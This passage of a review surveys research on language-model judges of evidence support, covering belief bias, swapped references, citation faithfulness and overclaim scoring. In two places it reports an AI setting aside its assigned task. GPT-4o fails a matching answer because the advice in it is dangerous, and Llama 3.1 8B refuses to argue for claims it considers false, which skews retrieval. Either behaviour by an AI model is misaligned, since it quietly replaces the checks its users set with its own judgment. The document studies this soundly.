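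Schopf and colleagues also found that the experts had given different labels to nearly identical cases. When a claim contained information missing from its reference, for instance, the experts sometimes called it contradicted and sometimes unverifiable. Classifiers trained on the experts' earlier labels could learn these habits, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o followed the written definitions. Some of the classifiers' lead may therefore come from learning these annotators' habits rather than from judging evidence better.

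When the team also asked DeepSeek-R1 to break each claim into parts and check them separately, its score fell to 0.44. The model tended to reject a whole claim over one detail that the reference did not mention, while the experts often accepted a claim if its overall meaning was right. Overclaims are often due to one unsupported detail, so the stricter approach would catch more of them, but the competition counted these rejections as errors.

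### Whether the quoted passage supports the verdict

Dey and Collomosse give an example in which a judge correctly accepts a claim, but the passage it quotes supports a different date. Their measure, the Warranted Supports Proportion (WSP), estimates how many of a judge's "supported" verdicts are admissible, with a word-for-word quotation from the evidence that entails the whole claim:

WSP = "supported" verdicts whose quoted passage entails the claim / all "supported" verdicts

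The entailment classifier DeBERTa checks whether each quoted passage entails the claim. If a judge returns 50 "supported" verdicts and the classifier confirms 20 of the quoted passages, WSP is 40%. A verdict without a usable quotation still counts toward the total, so it lowers the score.

Dey and Collomosse used four datasets. FEVER, from which they took 1,000 claims, and SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, provide one short piece of evidence for each claim. 5PILS and DP provide several retrieved documents, which a judge may have to combine. The judges were small, openly available models: Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and, for some comparisons, Qwen3-14B. The table shows results for direct prompting, in which a model returns a verdict and a quotation in one step.

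| Model | FEVER: accuracy / WSP | SciFact: accuracy / WSP | 5PILS: accuracy / WSP | DP: accuracy / WSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% / 68.7% | 69.7% / 48.1% | 71.8% / 50.2% | 57.9% / 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.7% / 47.8% | 67.6% / 29.9% | 76.4% / 34.9% | 67.4% / 29.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.7% / 49.7% | 76.1% / 40.0% | 74.8% / 44.8% | 61.9% / 37.2% |

On DP, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right verdict on 67.4% of all the claims, but only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts came with a quotation that passed the check. The second percentage, WSP, covers only the claims that the model accepted.

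Dey and Collomosse sort the failures into five categories. Suppose the claim is that a fire destroyed the Riverside market in March 2019.

| Category | What the judge might have quoted |
|---|---|
| Identity | A report of a fire at a different market |
| Predicate | A report that the Riverside market burned down in 2017 |
| Aggregation | One report of a small fire at the market in March 2019, and another of a flood that destroyed it later |
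| Undercutter | A report of the fire that the same newspaper withdrew the next day |
| Unable | Nothing, or text too garbled to judge |

They also propose SIFT, a method that collects evidence for the parts of a claim before judging the whole. The model divides the claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, leaving out any that the claim does not contain. It then copies passages from the documents that support or contradict each part, and the system combines the results into a provisional verdict.

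Stopping at that point lowered accuracy in most cases. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on FEVER, for example, fell from 88.7% to 61.1%, because a part such as "in March" means little without the rest of its sentence. SIFT therefore adds a step that Dey and Collomosse call claim-conditioned re-scoring. The model searches the evidence again for a passage that supports or contradicts the full claim, and the system checks that the passage appears in the documents. A supporting passage changes any other verdict to "supported", and a contradicting passage changes "supported" to "refuted". If the model finds neither, the provisional verdict stays the same.

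This step raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on FEVER to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset where dividing the claim had lowered accuracy, the step recovered about half of the loss. For Llama 3.1 8B on DP, the full method raised WSP from 29.7% to 68.1% but lowered accuracy from 67.4% to 53.8%. The gain in WSP came from dividing the claim, which had already raised it to 72.5% before re-scoring.

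### How well the measure works

Dey and Collomosse checked WSP against the human labels in FEVER and SciFact. In their version of these datasets, each claim comes with a single passage that human annotators selected. A "supported" verdict is therefore admissible if the annotators also labelled the claim "supported". On FEVER, the classifier confirmed only 61.6% of the admissible verdicts from direct prompting and wrongly passed 8.1% of the inadmissible ones. The paper's more favourable figures, 79% and 5.6%, are for SIFT's verdicts on the two datasets combined.

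These error rates allow a rough correction, which is simple arithmetic on the published figures and does not appear in the paper. If *p* is the true share of admissible verdicts, the expected score is:

WSP = 0.616 × *p* + 0.081 × (1 − *p*)

Gemma 2 9B's WSP on FEVER was 49.7%, which gives *p* = (0.497 − 0.081) / (0.616 − 0.081), or about 78%. Most of the gap between 49.7% and 100% would then come from the classifier's mistakes. The same correction raises Qwen3-4B's 68.7% to 113%, which is impossible. The error rates are averages over three models and evidently do not fit each one.

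The human labels support the same conclusion. They match 88% of the "supported" verdicts from direct prompting on FEVER and SciFact together. Combined with the classifier's error rates, this implies that annotators would have accepted roughly three-quarters of the verdicts that failed the check. DP has no comparable human labels, so the same correction is not possible for Llama 3.1 8B's 29.7%. Llama also sometimes left out a usable quotation, which lowers WSP even when the documents support the claim.

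WSP is more dependable for ranking similar systems. Dey and Collomosse recalculated it with MiniCheck, a classifier that Tang, Laban and Durrett released in 2024 to check machine-written sentences against source documents. MiniCheck is at least as prone to missing valid support as the original classifier. Among the FEVER verdicts from direct prompting, it confirmed 53.4% of the admissible ones and 6.9% of the inadmissible ones. But the two classifiers ranked 32 results from SIFT, with and without a later rule-based check, similarly, with a correlation of 0.89.

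That comparison leaves out direct prompting, where the ranking is less certain. All three models had a higher WSP with SIFT than with direct prompting on both FEVER and SciFact, but only 76% of SIFT's "supported" verdicts matched the human labels, compared with 88% of those from direct prompting. SIFT may have produced better quotations while accepting more claims that it should have rejected. WSP is therefore better for ranking systems than for measuring the size of the gap between them, provided that the systems choose their quotations in similar ways.

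The quotations of much stronger models show a similar pattern. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured how well models support their own clinical claims with word-for-word quotations, using other models as judges. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the quotations fully supported 38.9% of Claude Opus 5's cited claims and 76.3% of GPT-5.4's. With a different judge, the figures were 29.6% and 64.1%. GPT-5.4 was well ahead in both cases, but the estimates differed by 9 and 12 percentage points. Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's other quotations gave partial support, so the result depends on how much of a claim one quotation must cover to count as full support. Comparing model judges also doesn't show which one a clinician would agree with.

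### Claims that misrepresent a real study

False health claims often cite genuine studies that do not support them. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, tested models on 84 such claims, each with the cited study and a review by experts at the fact-checking organisation Health Feedback. The expected verdict was always "incorrect", but the models could also answer "correct" or "not enough information". The table shows how often each model answered "incorrect" and "correct", averaged over three runs.

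| Model | No study: incorrect / correct | Full study, short prompt: incorrect / correct | Full study, detailed prompt: incorrect / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.9% / 7.5% | 32.5% / 20.6% | 74.6% / 15.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% / 12.7% | 19.8% / 32.1% | 44.6% / 38.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% / 4.8% | 39.7% / 30.6% | 73.4% / 23.8% |

The detailed prompt required the models to summarise the study, work out what the claim asserts, and check the claim for distorted or exaggerated findings. It also defined "incorrect" to include claims that misrepresent a study as well as those the study contradicts. This definition may explain some of the improvement over the short prompt. Under FEVER's labels, a claim that goes beyond its study without contradicting it would count as "not enough information", which was GPT-5's answer 46.8% of the time with the short prompt.

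The "correct" verdicts are harder to excuse, because the model accepted a misrepresentation despite having access to the study. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 38.6% of its verdicts, even with the detailed prompt.

Ghafoor and colleagues also compared the models' reasons with the experts'. They used GPT-5 to break each explanation of an "incorrect" verdict into separate arguments, each ending in a named fallacy such as hasty generalisation. A model's argument matched an expert's if it named the same fallacy and described the study and the error similarly enough. Only 19% of GPT-5's arguments matched, compared with 12% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 10% of Qwen3-32B's.

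Many of the unmatched arguments were still reasonable. For one claim about hydroxychloroquine, the experts and the model both objected to a hasty generalisation, but the model added that the claim left out relevant evidence. Ghafoor and colleagues checked whether the other arguments were faithful to the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict, and accepted between 80% and 87% of each model's arguments. The same three models scored relevance and sufficiency, so they were partly marking their own work. One researcher, who knew which model had written each argument, checked faithfulness, and nobody measured how often a second person would have agreed.

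Surprisingly, all three models recognised the false claims more often when they had no study to read. The prompts differed, so the study may not account for the whole change. But a model that has memorised that a health claim is false can answer "incorrect" without judging any evidence, and the models may have been trained on the expert reviews, which had been on the public web. On ten newer claims from 2025 and 2026, the models still answered "incorrect" 70% to 80% of the time, but ten claims are too few to rule out memorisation. The test also contained no accurate claims, so a judge that answered "incorrect" to everything would have scored 100%.

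## Experiments that set the evidence against what the model believes

Most test sets cannot show whether a judge is assessing support or truth, because nearly all of their supported claims are also true. Test builders usually take supported claims from reliable sources and often make unsupported ones by altering true claims, which tends to make them false. Suppose a test has 100 claims, of which 45 are supported and true, 45 are unsupported and false, 5 are supported but false, and 5 are unsupported but true. A judge that labeled every true claim supported and every false claim unsupported would score 90% without reading the evidence, the same score as a judge that read all the evidence and misjudged one claim in ten.

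Researchers can tell whether a model is judging support or relying on its own beliefs by testing it on many claims where the two conflict. Some write arguments whose conclusions clash with common knowledge, and others change the evidence so that it contradicts what the model learned in training. In both kinds of test, a model that judges support should follow the evidence, even when the verdict looks absurd.

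### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

A syllogism is a deductive argument with two premises and a conclusion, and a valid one offers the strictest kind of support. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion:

> All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.

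The first premise and the conclusion are false, but if every mammal did walk, whales would have to walk too. The argument has the same form as "all birds have feathers, robins are birds, therefore robins have feathers", which people readily accept.

Their example of an invalid argument with a believable conclusion is harder to spot:

> All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

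All three statements are true, but the premises do not rule out that roses are something else that needs water. The flaw in the reasoning is obvious when the same form leads to a false conclusion, as in "all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, therefore mice are insects". Psychologists had documented belief bias with arguments like these by the early 1980s.

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 and made three variants of each: one with nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", one with the premises in reverse order, and one with both changes. The prompt told the models to answer "correct" if the conclusion followed from the premises and "incorrect" if it did not. This wording may have caused some confusion, since in everyday speech a "correct" conclusion is a true one.

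The team measured belief bias by comparing accuracy on arguments where logic and believability agree with accuracy on arguments where they conflict. Twelve of the 14 models did better when the two agreed, and the average difference across all 14 was 10.8 percentage points.

| Model | Logic and believability agree | Logic and believability conflict | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% | +0.8 |
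| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.2% | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | +7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | +31.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | +46.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 |

Part of this difference comes from an imbalance between the two groups rather than from belief. Poddar and colleagues counted the nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which left the groups with different shares of invalid arguments. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" group are invalid, compared with only 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A model that called every argument invalid would therefore score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, and appear to have a belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments.

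Each model's error rates on valid and invalid arguments give a rough estimate of the difference that its general leaning toward accepting or rejecting arguments would produce on its own. Subtracting this estimate, a correction the paper does not make, reduces the average bias from 10.8 points to about 4. For Gemma 3 27B, which accepts too many arguments, the result changes from −13.7 points to about +11. Many of the models therefore still show belief bias, but it is smaller than the uncorrected average suggests. Four models, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.6, showed a difference of less than 2 points even before the correction.

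### Validity and truth inside the model

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, avoided this imbalance by comparing valid arguments only with valid ones, and invalid arguments only with invalid ones. They wrote 1,280 syllogisms on subjects such as labradors, dogs and canines, and tested ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The table shows how often two of these models judged an argument valid when they answered at once and when they wrote out their reasoning first.

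| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B: at once / with reasoning | Qwen3-14B: at once / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100% / 98.7% | 97.3% / 95.3% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% / 93.1% | 60.9% / 92.5% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 32.5% / 13.4% | 9.2% / 0.9% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 2.0% / 0.0% | 2.9% / 0.1% |

When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, a false conclusion lowered its acceptance of valid arguments by 39 points, and a true conclusion raised its acceptance of invalid arguments by 31 points. Bertolazzi and colleagues call the average of these two gaps the content effect, which was 34.8 points here. The third row of the table matters most for overclaims, because a checker who approves an overclaim that happens to be true makes the same mistake as a model that accepts an invalid argument because its conclusion is true.

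Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the cause in the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that hold a model's intermediate results as it processes text. They averaged the activations just before the model answered "valid" and subtracted the average just before it answered "invalid", which gave a direction that represents validity in the model. They found a direction for truth in the same way, by having the model label the conclusions alone as true or false.

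The two directions were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.48 and 0.64 for these two models. For two control concepts, one of which used the same vocabulary of dogs and canines, similarity with the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13.

The team tested whether the similarity between the truth and validity directions affected the model's judgements. Adding or subtracting the truth direction while the model judged validity reversed many of its verdicts, and the validity direction had the same effect on judgements of truth. These effects appeared only in some of the later layers of the network. Models and prompts with more similar directions also tended to have larger content effects.

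Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to separate the model's concepts of truth and validity. They subtracted its average activations during the truth task from its average activations during the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference to its activations while it judged arguments. At the layer where this worked best, the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B fell from 34.8 points to 7.2. But overall accuracy hardly changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model must have made new mistakes on arguments it had previously judged correctly.

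In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 21.3 points to 4.3. The paper also reports that the model's accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70%, but it gives the same 96.70% for written reasoning, so the figure may be a copying error.

Written reasoning reduced the content effect without any change to the activations, although the validity and truth directions stayed about as similar as before. Bertolazzi and colleagues do not know why models mix up the two concepts. They guess that training text contains few valid arguments with false premises, a weakness it would share with ordinary test sets.

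*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) found content effects beyond arguments about animals and plants, in reasoning about what is obligatory or permitted and about what is certain or possible. One of its unbelievable statements was "It is not obligatory to care for your children".

### Grading against a false reference

It is clear whether a syllogism's conclusion follows from its premises, but few users ask a judge to check one. The experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which judges graded answers against a false reference, is closer to ordinary use. It covered 13 judges and four sets of questions. Each question had a true reference, a false one, and a full-sentence answer matching each. Of the four possible combinations, a judge should have passed the two in which the answer matched the reference and failed the other two.

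The researchers chose false references in two main ways. For a random swap, they took another answer of the same type from the same set of questions, so a question about a goalkeeper might get the name of someone who never played football. For a plausible swap, they had GPT-5 generate a believable wrong answer, such as the name of another goalkeeper. The table shows accuracy on science questions before and after each swap.

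| Judge | Random swap: before → after | Plausible swap: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% → 35.1% | 84.7% → 69.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

When the reference is false, the judge should pass the answer that matches it and fail the true answer. A judge that graded only by truth would do the reverse and score 0%. A judge that passed only answers that were both true and matched the reference would fail both answers and score 50%. GPT-4o's 49.8% fits this second pattern, in which the judge wrongly rejects the matching answer, so the score does not mean that it was guessing.

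Scores below 50% show that some judges also made the opposite mistake. To score 35.1%, Qwen-2.5-72B must have accepted the true answer on at least 30% of the questions, even though the reference contradicted it.

Larger models were not consistently better at following the reference, but models trained to reason before answering did much better. After a random swap, the accuracy of Qwen-3-30B-think, a reasoning model, was 36 points higher than that of Qwen-3-30B, its non-reasoning version. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any set of questions. Lee and colleagues describe the problem as a fundamental limitation of model judges. Their results support this for GPT-4o and most of the open models, but much less for GPT-5.

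Changing the prompt helped GPT-4o only a little. On science questions with random swaps, its loss was 48.7 points with the standard prompt, 34.1 points with a firmer instruction to follow the reference, and 66.2 points when it was asked to reason step by step. With plausible swaps, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from 22.0 points to 17.8. Lee and colleagues suggest that when the reference differs greatly from the model's stored knowledge, writing out the reasoning gives that knowledge more influence.

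Two other results suggest that stored knowledge is the cause. The loss was greater when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. It was smaller for facts that change quickly, such as who currently holds a title, which a model is less likely to remember with confidence.

The researchers also ran a control using questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original reference. They made the judge's answer the new reference, so the new reference agreed with its stored knowledge. The loss almost disappeared, which shows that swapping a reference does no harm in itself.

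However, the control is inconclusive. On these questions the original reference contradicts the judge's belief, so a judge that favored its beliefs over the reference should have been less accurate with the original than with the swap, but its accuracy was nearly the same with both. Perhaps the judge held these beliefs only weakly, since they were on questions where its answer disagreed with the dataset. This explanation would fit the result for fast-changing facts, but the control cannot confirm it.

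A judge without a reference depends even more on its own knowledge. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) compared model judges with human experts on whether 1,200 answers were correct. The judges agreed with the experts much less on questions that the judges could not answer correctly themselves. High average agreement can hide this weakness if most questions are easy for the judge.

Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving the judge a correct reference written by a person. With such references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-4o did with references written by a model. But the swapped-reference results show that a judge may not follow a reference that contradicts what it believes, and a correct reference is most useful when that belief is wrong.

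### Judging answers drawn from a passage

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) studied longer pieces of evidence. They first asked a model the same question in several ways and kept only the beliefs that it stated consistently. They then gave it a passage that agreed with a belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model believed that rocks thrown up by an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an absurd one to a dance party.

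When told to answer only from the passage, all six models did worse if the passage contradicted their beliefs. GPT-5.2, the newest of them, had the largest gap, scoring about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on passages that matched its beliefs. GPT-5, by contrast, lost little in the swapped-reference experiment. The models and the tasks both differ, and noticing that two short answers match is probably easier than working out an answer from a passage that seems ridiculous.

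The passage also affected GPT-5.2's answers when the instruction was to ignore it and answer from memory. Accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with the model's memory, 71.8% when it contradicted that memory absurdly and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. So the model had trouble relying on only one of the two, whichever the instruction named, rather than simply preferring its memory to the evidence.

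GPT-4o judged whether each of 50 written answers matched a reference answer. Its agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the annotators. With so few answers, this difference amounts to only a handful of verdicts. In one disagreement, the question was whether a person can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "yes". The written answer also said yes, but it repeated its source's advice to polish the tooth with sandpaper and apply motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

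*Task Matters* warns that newer models may be worse judges, because GPT-5.2 did so poorly when the passage conflicted with its knowledge. This is a prediction, since the researchers did not test GPT-5.2 as a judge.

### What the model thought before it saw the evidence

A model can give a wrong verdict because it started with the wrong belief or because it misread the evidence. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by asking for a verdict first without evidence and then with it. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model search results to work from.) They asked about each claim several times without evidence, and counted the model as confident if it always gave the same verdict and unsure if its verdicts varied.

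The model then received accurate evidence if its first verdict was wrong and false evidence if that verdict was right. GPT-4o had made the false evidence by altering the accurate evidence. The table shows how often four of the seven models changed their verdict.

| Model | Confident and wrong, given accurate evidence | Unsure and wrong, given accurate evidence | Confident and right, given false evidence |
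|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 40.8% | 67.0% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.7% | 60.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 47.4% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8% | 40.2% | 70.1% |

All seven models corrected confident errors less often than unsure ones, and none corrected even half of its confident errors. One would expect this if a firmly held belief competes with the evidence. But the claims a model gets confidently wrong may also have the most difficult evidence, which would be a simpler explanation for some of the failures.

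Belief alone cannot explain the last column. Llama 3 8B was equally confident in both cases, but false evidence changed its verdict more than twice as often as accurate evidence did. One possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote the false evidence specifically to contradict the facts, while the accurate evidence came from fact-checks that may have been less direct.

The same study includes 3,995 claims about events in 2024 and 2025, after the models' training ended. Llama 3 8B accepted accurate evidence for 95% of the claims it had confidently rejected, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for only 29%. The models cannot have memorised the answers, so these claims should be the fairest test of whether a model can judge support. But all the claims are true, so a model that tends to say "supported" will score well even if it doesn't read the evidence carefully.

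A model's beliefs can also affect which evidence reaches the judge. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) studied a fact-checking system in which a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes an imaginary fact-check of a claim and the system searches for documents that resemble it. They had the model write one version in favour of each claim and another against it. Only 42% of the documents found by either search were found by both.

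The model sometimes refused to write in favour of a claim it considered false, which biases the search towards evidence against the claim. The final verdicts changed little in this system, but even a judge that assessed each document perfectly would have received a one-sided selection.

Bakke and Heggelund gave the same model 500 claims without any documents. It returned "not enough evidence" for only 47% of them and a different verdict for the rest.

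### Citations that did not produce the claim

A chatbot can also state something from memory and then attach a citation to it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often this happens. They gave a model a question with five retrieved passages and looked for a number, usually a date, that appeared in both its answer and the passages. They then replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and their titles, and asked the question again.

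Suppose the passages say a bridge opened in 1932, and the researchers change the year to 1961. If the model now answers 1961, it took the date from the passages, but if it still answers 1932, it took it from memory.

Of the 426 answers in which Qwen2.5-7B gave one date or the other, 35 (8.2%) came from memory. The rate ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell to 4.6% when the false date was only 2 to 5 years away from the original.

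A model usually used the passages even when it could answer without them. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original value without any passages in 220 cases, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases.

All 35 remembered answers carried a citation. Abbas and colleagues tested whether an entailment classifier could identify them by checking each answer against the passage it cited. The AUROC was 0.532 (likely range 0.415 to 0.646), where 0.5 is chance. Three other entailment models did no better when given all of the retrieved passages.

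Abbas and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so a check for agreement will always succeed. They conclude that the failure comes from the method, not from a weak classifier.

Their own figures do not fit this explanation. The researchers had removed the original value from every passage, so none of the 35 remembered answers could cite a passage that contained it. In the bridge example, the answer is 1932, but the cited passage gives 1961. A sound check should have rejected that answer. The classifier instead scored the remembered answers higher on average (0.329) than the answers that followed the passages (0.214).

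Among the cited answers that came from the passages, 96.5% cited a passage containing the value they stated, so a much simpler check, which only looked for that value in the cited passage, would have had an AUROC of about 0.98. The more likely explanation is that the classifiers overlooked a changed number in a passage that otherwise matched the answer. If so, the result reflects how sensitive these classifiers are to such changes, and a capable model judge might do much better.

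The argument about citations holds in ordinary use, where nobody has altered the passages. When the passage and the model's memory both give 1932, comparing them can't show which one the answer came from. This matters to a reader who treats the citation as a record of how the model reached its answer, but not to one who only wants to know whether the passage supports the date, which it does.

### When a judge is right to resist

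A model should not believe all the evidence it receives, because search results often contain errors, outdated pages and deliberate falsehoods. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior* takes this view and counts a model as successful when it keeps a correct verdict despite false evidence. By that standard, DeepSeek-v3 did best of the seven models, partly because it kept 72% of its confident, correct verdicts.

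Similar behaviour counts as a failure in the swapped-reference experiment. The two standards are compatible because the model is told to judge whether an answer matches a reference in this experiment, and whether a claim is true in the other. Lee and colleagues defend their unrealistic references on the same grounds.

That defence depends on the judge understanding which question it has to answer. An instruction such as "check this claim against the sources" could mean either question. Even with a clear instruction, a person marking a quiz might suspect a clerical error if the official answer to a question about goalkeepers were someone who never played football. She would probably ask before marking anyone wrong, but a judge that can return only "correct" or "incorrect" cannot ask. Some of the loss from random swaps may therefore reflect reasonable doubt about the reference answer. Plausible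 swaps give less reason for such doubt, but GPT-4o still lost 22 points on science questions when the swaps were plausible.

A judge could avoid the dilemma if it had somewhere to record its doubts. In *Cited but Unused*, Qwen2.5-14B did this without being asked in about a quarter of cases. It reported the altered value from the passages, gave the value it remembered, and said the source seemed wrong.

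A model judge could fill in one field for whether the evidence supports the claim and another for any reason to distrust the evidence. Rashkin and colleagues' instructions to human raters also separate support from the source's accuracy. With two fields, GPT-4o could have marked the toothache answer as matching its reference and still warned against the motor oil.

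## Judging how far real scientific and clinical claims overstate their evidence

Many of the claims in the tests so far were true statements that someone had altered, and the judge had to sort them into two or three classes. Claims in published research are harder to sort. Scientists seldom contradict their own results, but they often claim somewhat more than those results support, and readers can reasonably disagree about when a claim goes too far.

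### A scale of causal strength

Researchers studying exaggeration in health news have used a four-level scale of causal claims. The examples below refer to the study of civil servants who drank coffee.

| Level | Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relationship | The researchers recorded how much coffee the men drank. |
| 1 | Correlational | Coffee drinkers developed high blood pressure less often. |
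| 2 | Conditional causal | Coffee may protect against high blood pressure. |
| 3 | Direct causal | Coffee protects against high blood pressure. |

Wright and Augenstein (2021) used these levels in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* to compare press releases with the papers they announced. A press release exaggerates if its main claim is at a higher level than the paper's. In *The Association Between Exaggeration in Health Related Science News and Academic Press Releases*, Sumner and colleagues (2014) coded 462 press releases from British universities on a similar but finer scale and found exaggerated causal claims in about a third of them.

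The scale measures only how strongly a claim asserts causation, including some of the doubt it expresses. If a paper says that coffee may prevent high blood pressure and the press release says that it may prevent heart attacks, both claims are at level 2, even though the press release changed the outcome. The method also compares one text with another rather than with the evidence, so it doesn't flag a press release that repeats an overclaim from the paper's abstract.

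### Scoring claims against the rest of the paper

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for overclaims in papers by comparing the claims in each abstract and introduction with the evidence in the rest of the text. They used 872 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two large machine learning conferences with public peer reviews. To limit the effect of reviewer disagreement, they kept only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall score.

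Eight openly available language models picked out the sentences in which authors stated their own findings, and a majority vote decided which to keep, giving 10,641 claims. The models then searched the body of each paper for supporting evidence. They returned the numbers of the relevant sentences instead of copying them, so they could not invent quotations. The five models that could read images also picked out the relevant tables and figures. The average claim had about 27 pieces of evidence. In a manual check of 100 pairings, the models had labelled over 91% correctly.

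The instructions called for sentences that support the claim, so the models that scored it may never have received sentences that weaken it, such as an admission that the method failed on half of the datasets.

Each model scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). It scored the claim once using only the paper's evidence, and once more for each peer review, with that review added to the evidence. A claim's label in the test set is the average of all its scores.

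The reviews raised the scores by only 0.028 on average. After a model saw a review, 73% of the scores that had started below 0.3 rose, and 79% of those that had started above 0.7 fell. James and colleagues interpret this as calibration, with the reviews correcting scores at both ends. But scores would also move towards the middle if the models gave somewhat different answers each time. A claim that scores 0.9 once will often score lower the next time, because the 0.9 was partly luck. Scoring the claims twice without a review would distinguish between these explanations.

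Seeing the reviews also raised the average correlation between the models' scores by about 10%. This agreement is weak evidence that the scores improved, because models that read the same review are likely to adjust their scores in the same direction whether or not the reviewer is right.

Two evaluators with PhD-level knowledge of the field each rated 30 of the claims on a five-point scale. Agreement between their ratings and the automatic scores was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. James and colleagues call this substantial, but Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the statistic, suggested a minimum of about 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. With only 30 claims, the true figure could be well above or below 0.62.

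### What the trained models learned

James and colleagues trained one set of models to find the evidence for a claim and another to score how far the claim overstates that evidence. The best evidence finder, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, placed 48% of a claim's supporting passages among its top 20 results, up from 41% before training. Claims in the test set had 23 supporting passages on average, so even a perfect system could not reach 100%.

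The overstatement scores were evaluated with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 only if a model's scores equal the labels. Suppose three claims have labels of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a model gives them 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. An ordinary correlation would be 1, because it ignores the fact that every score is 0.3 too high, but the concordance is only 0.37.

| Model | Before training | Trained on text | Trained on text and images |
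|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.323 | 0.529 | 0.578 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.106 | 0.418 | 0.479 |
| LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B | 0.088 | 0.230 | 0.317 |

Among the models without special training, GPT-5-mini and Ovis2-34B did best, at 0.493. A small trained model thus beat much larger ones, although GPT-5-mini is no longer a leading model. The labels came from a panel of language models, one of them a larger relative of Qwen3-VL-8B, so the trained models may have partly learned how this panel scores claims. Humans checked the panel's scores but not those of the trained models.

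Adding images of figures and tables raised concordance by only 0.05 to 0.09, while training on text alone had raised it by 0.14 to 0.31. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.463 without images, close to the best untrained model that had them. James and colleagues suggest that the models reason poorly about visual evidence, which would be a serious weakness in a field where the main result is often a table of numbers.

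Another possible reason is that the models judge claims largely by their wording. In a case study, the team wrote several versions of one claim for the same evidence. The trained Qwen3-VL-8B gave 0.1 to a version beginning "Our observations suggest" and 0.85 to one beginning "We formally prove". Both scores are reasonable, because the paper contained experiments and no proof. But a model that had only learned to give high scores to claims containing the word "prove" would have produced similar results.

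A more informative experiment would do the opposite, keeping "We formally prove" and supplying a paper that does contain the proof. A model that judges support should then lower its overstatement score. This would test whether the score responds to the evidence, whereas the case study tested whether it responds to the claim. The distinction matters most for cautiously worded overclaims, such as "our observations suggest" followed by a conclusion about a population that nobody studied.

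### Counting overclaims in interpretability research

Counting how many of a field's claims overstate their evidence requires a cut-off between acceptable and excessive claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attempted such a count for interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, by annotating 186 claims from 50 papers.

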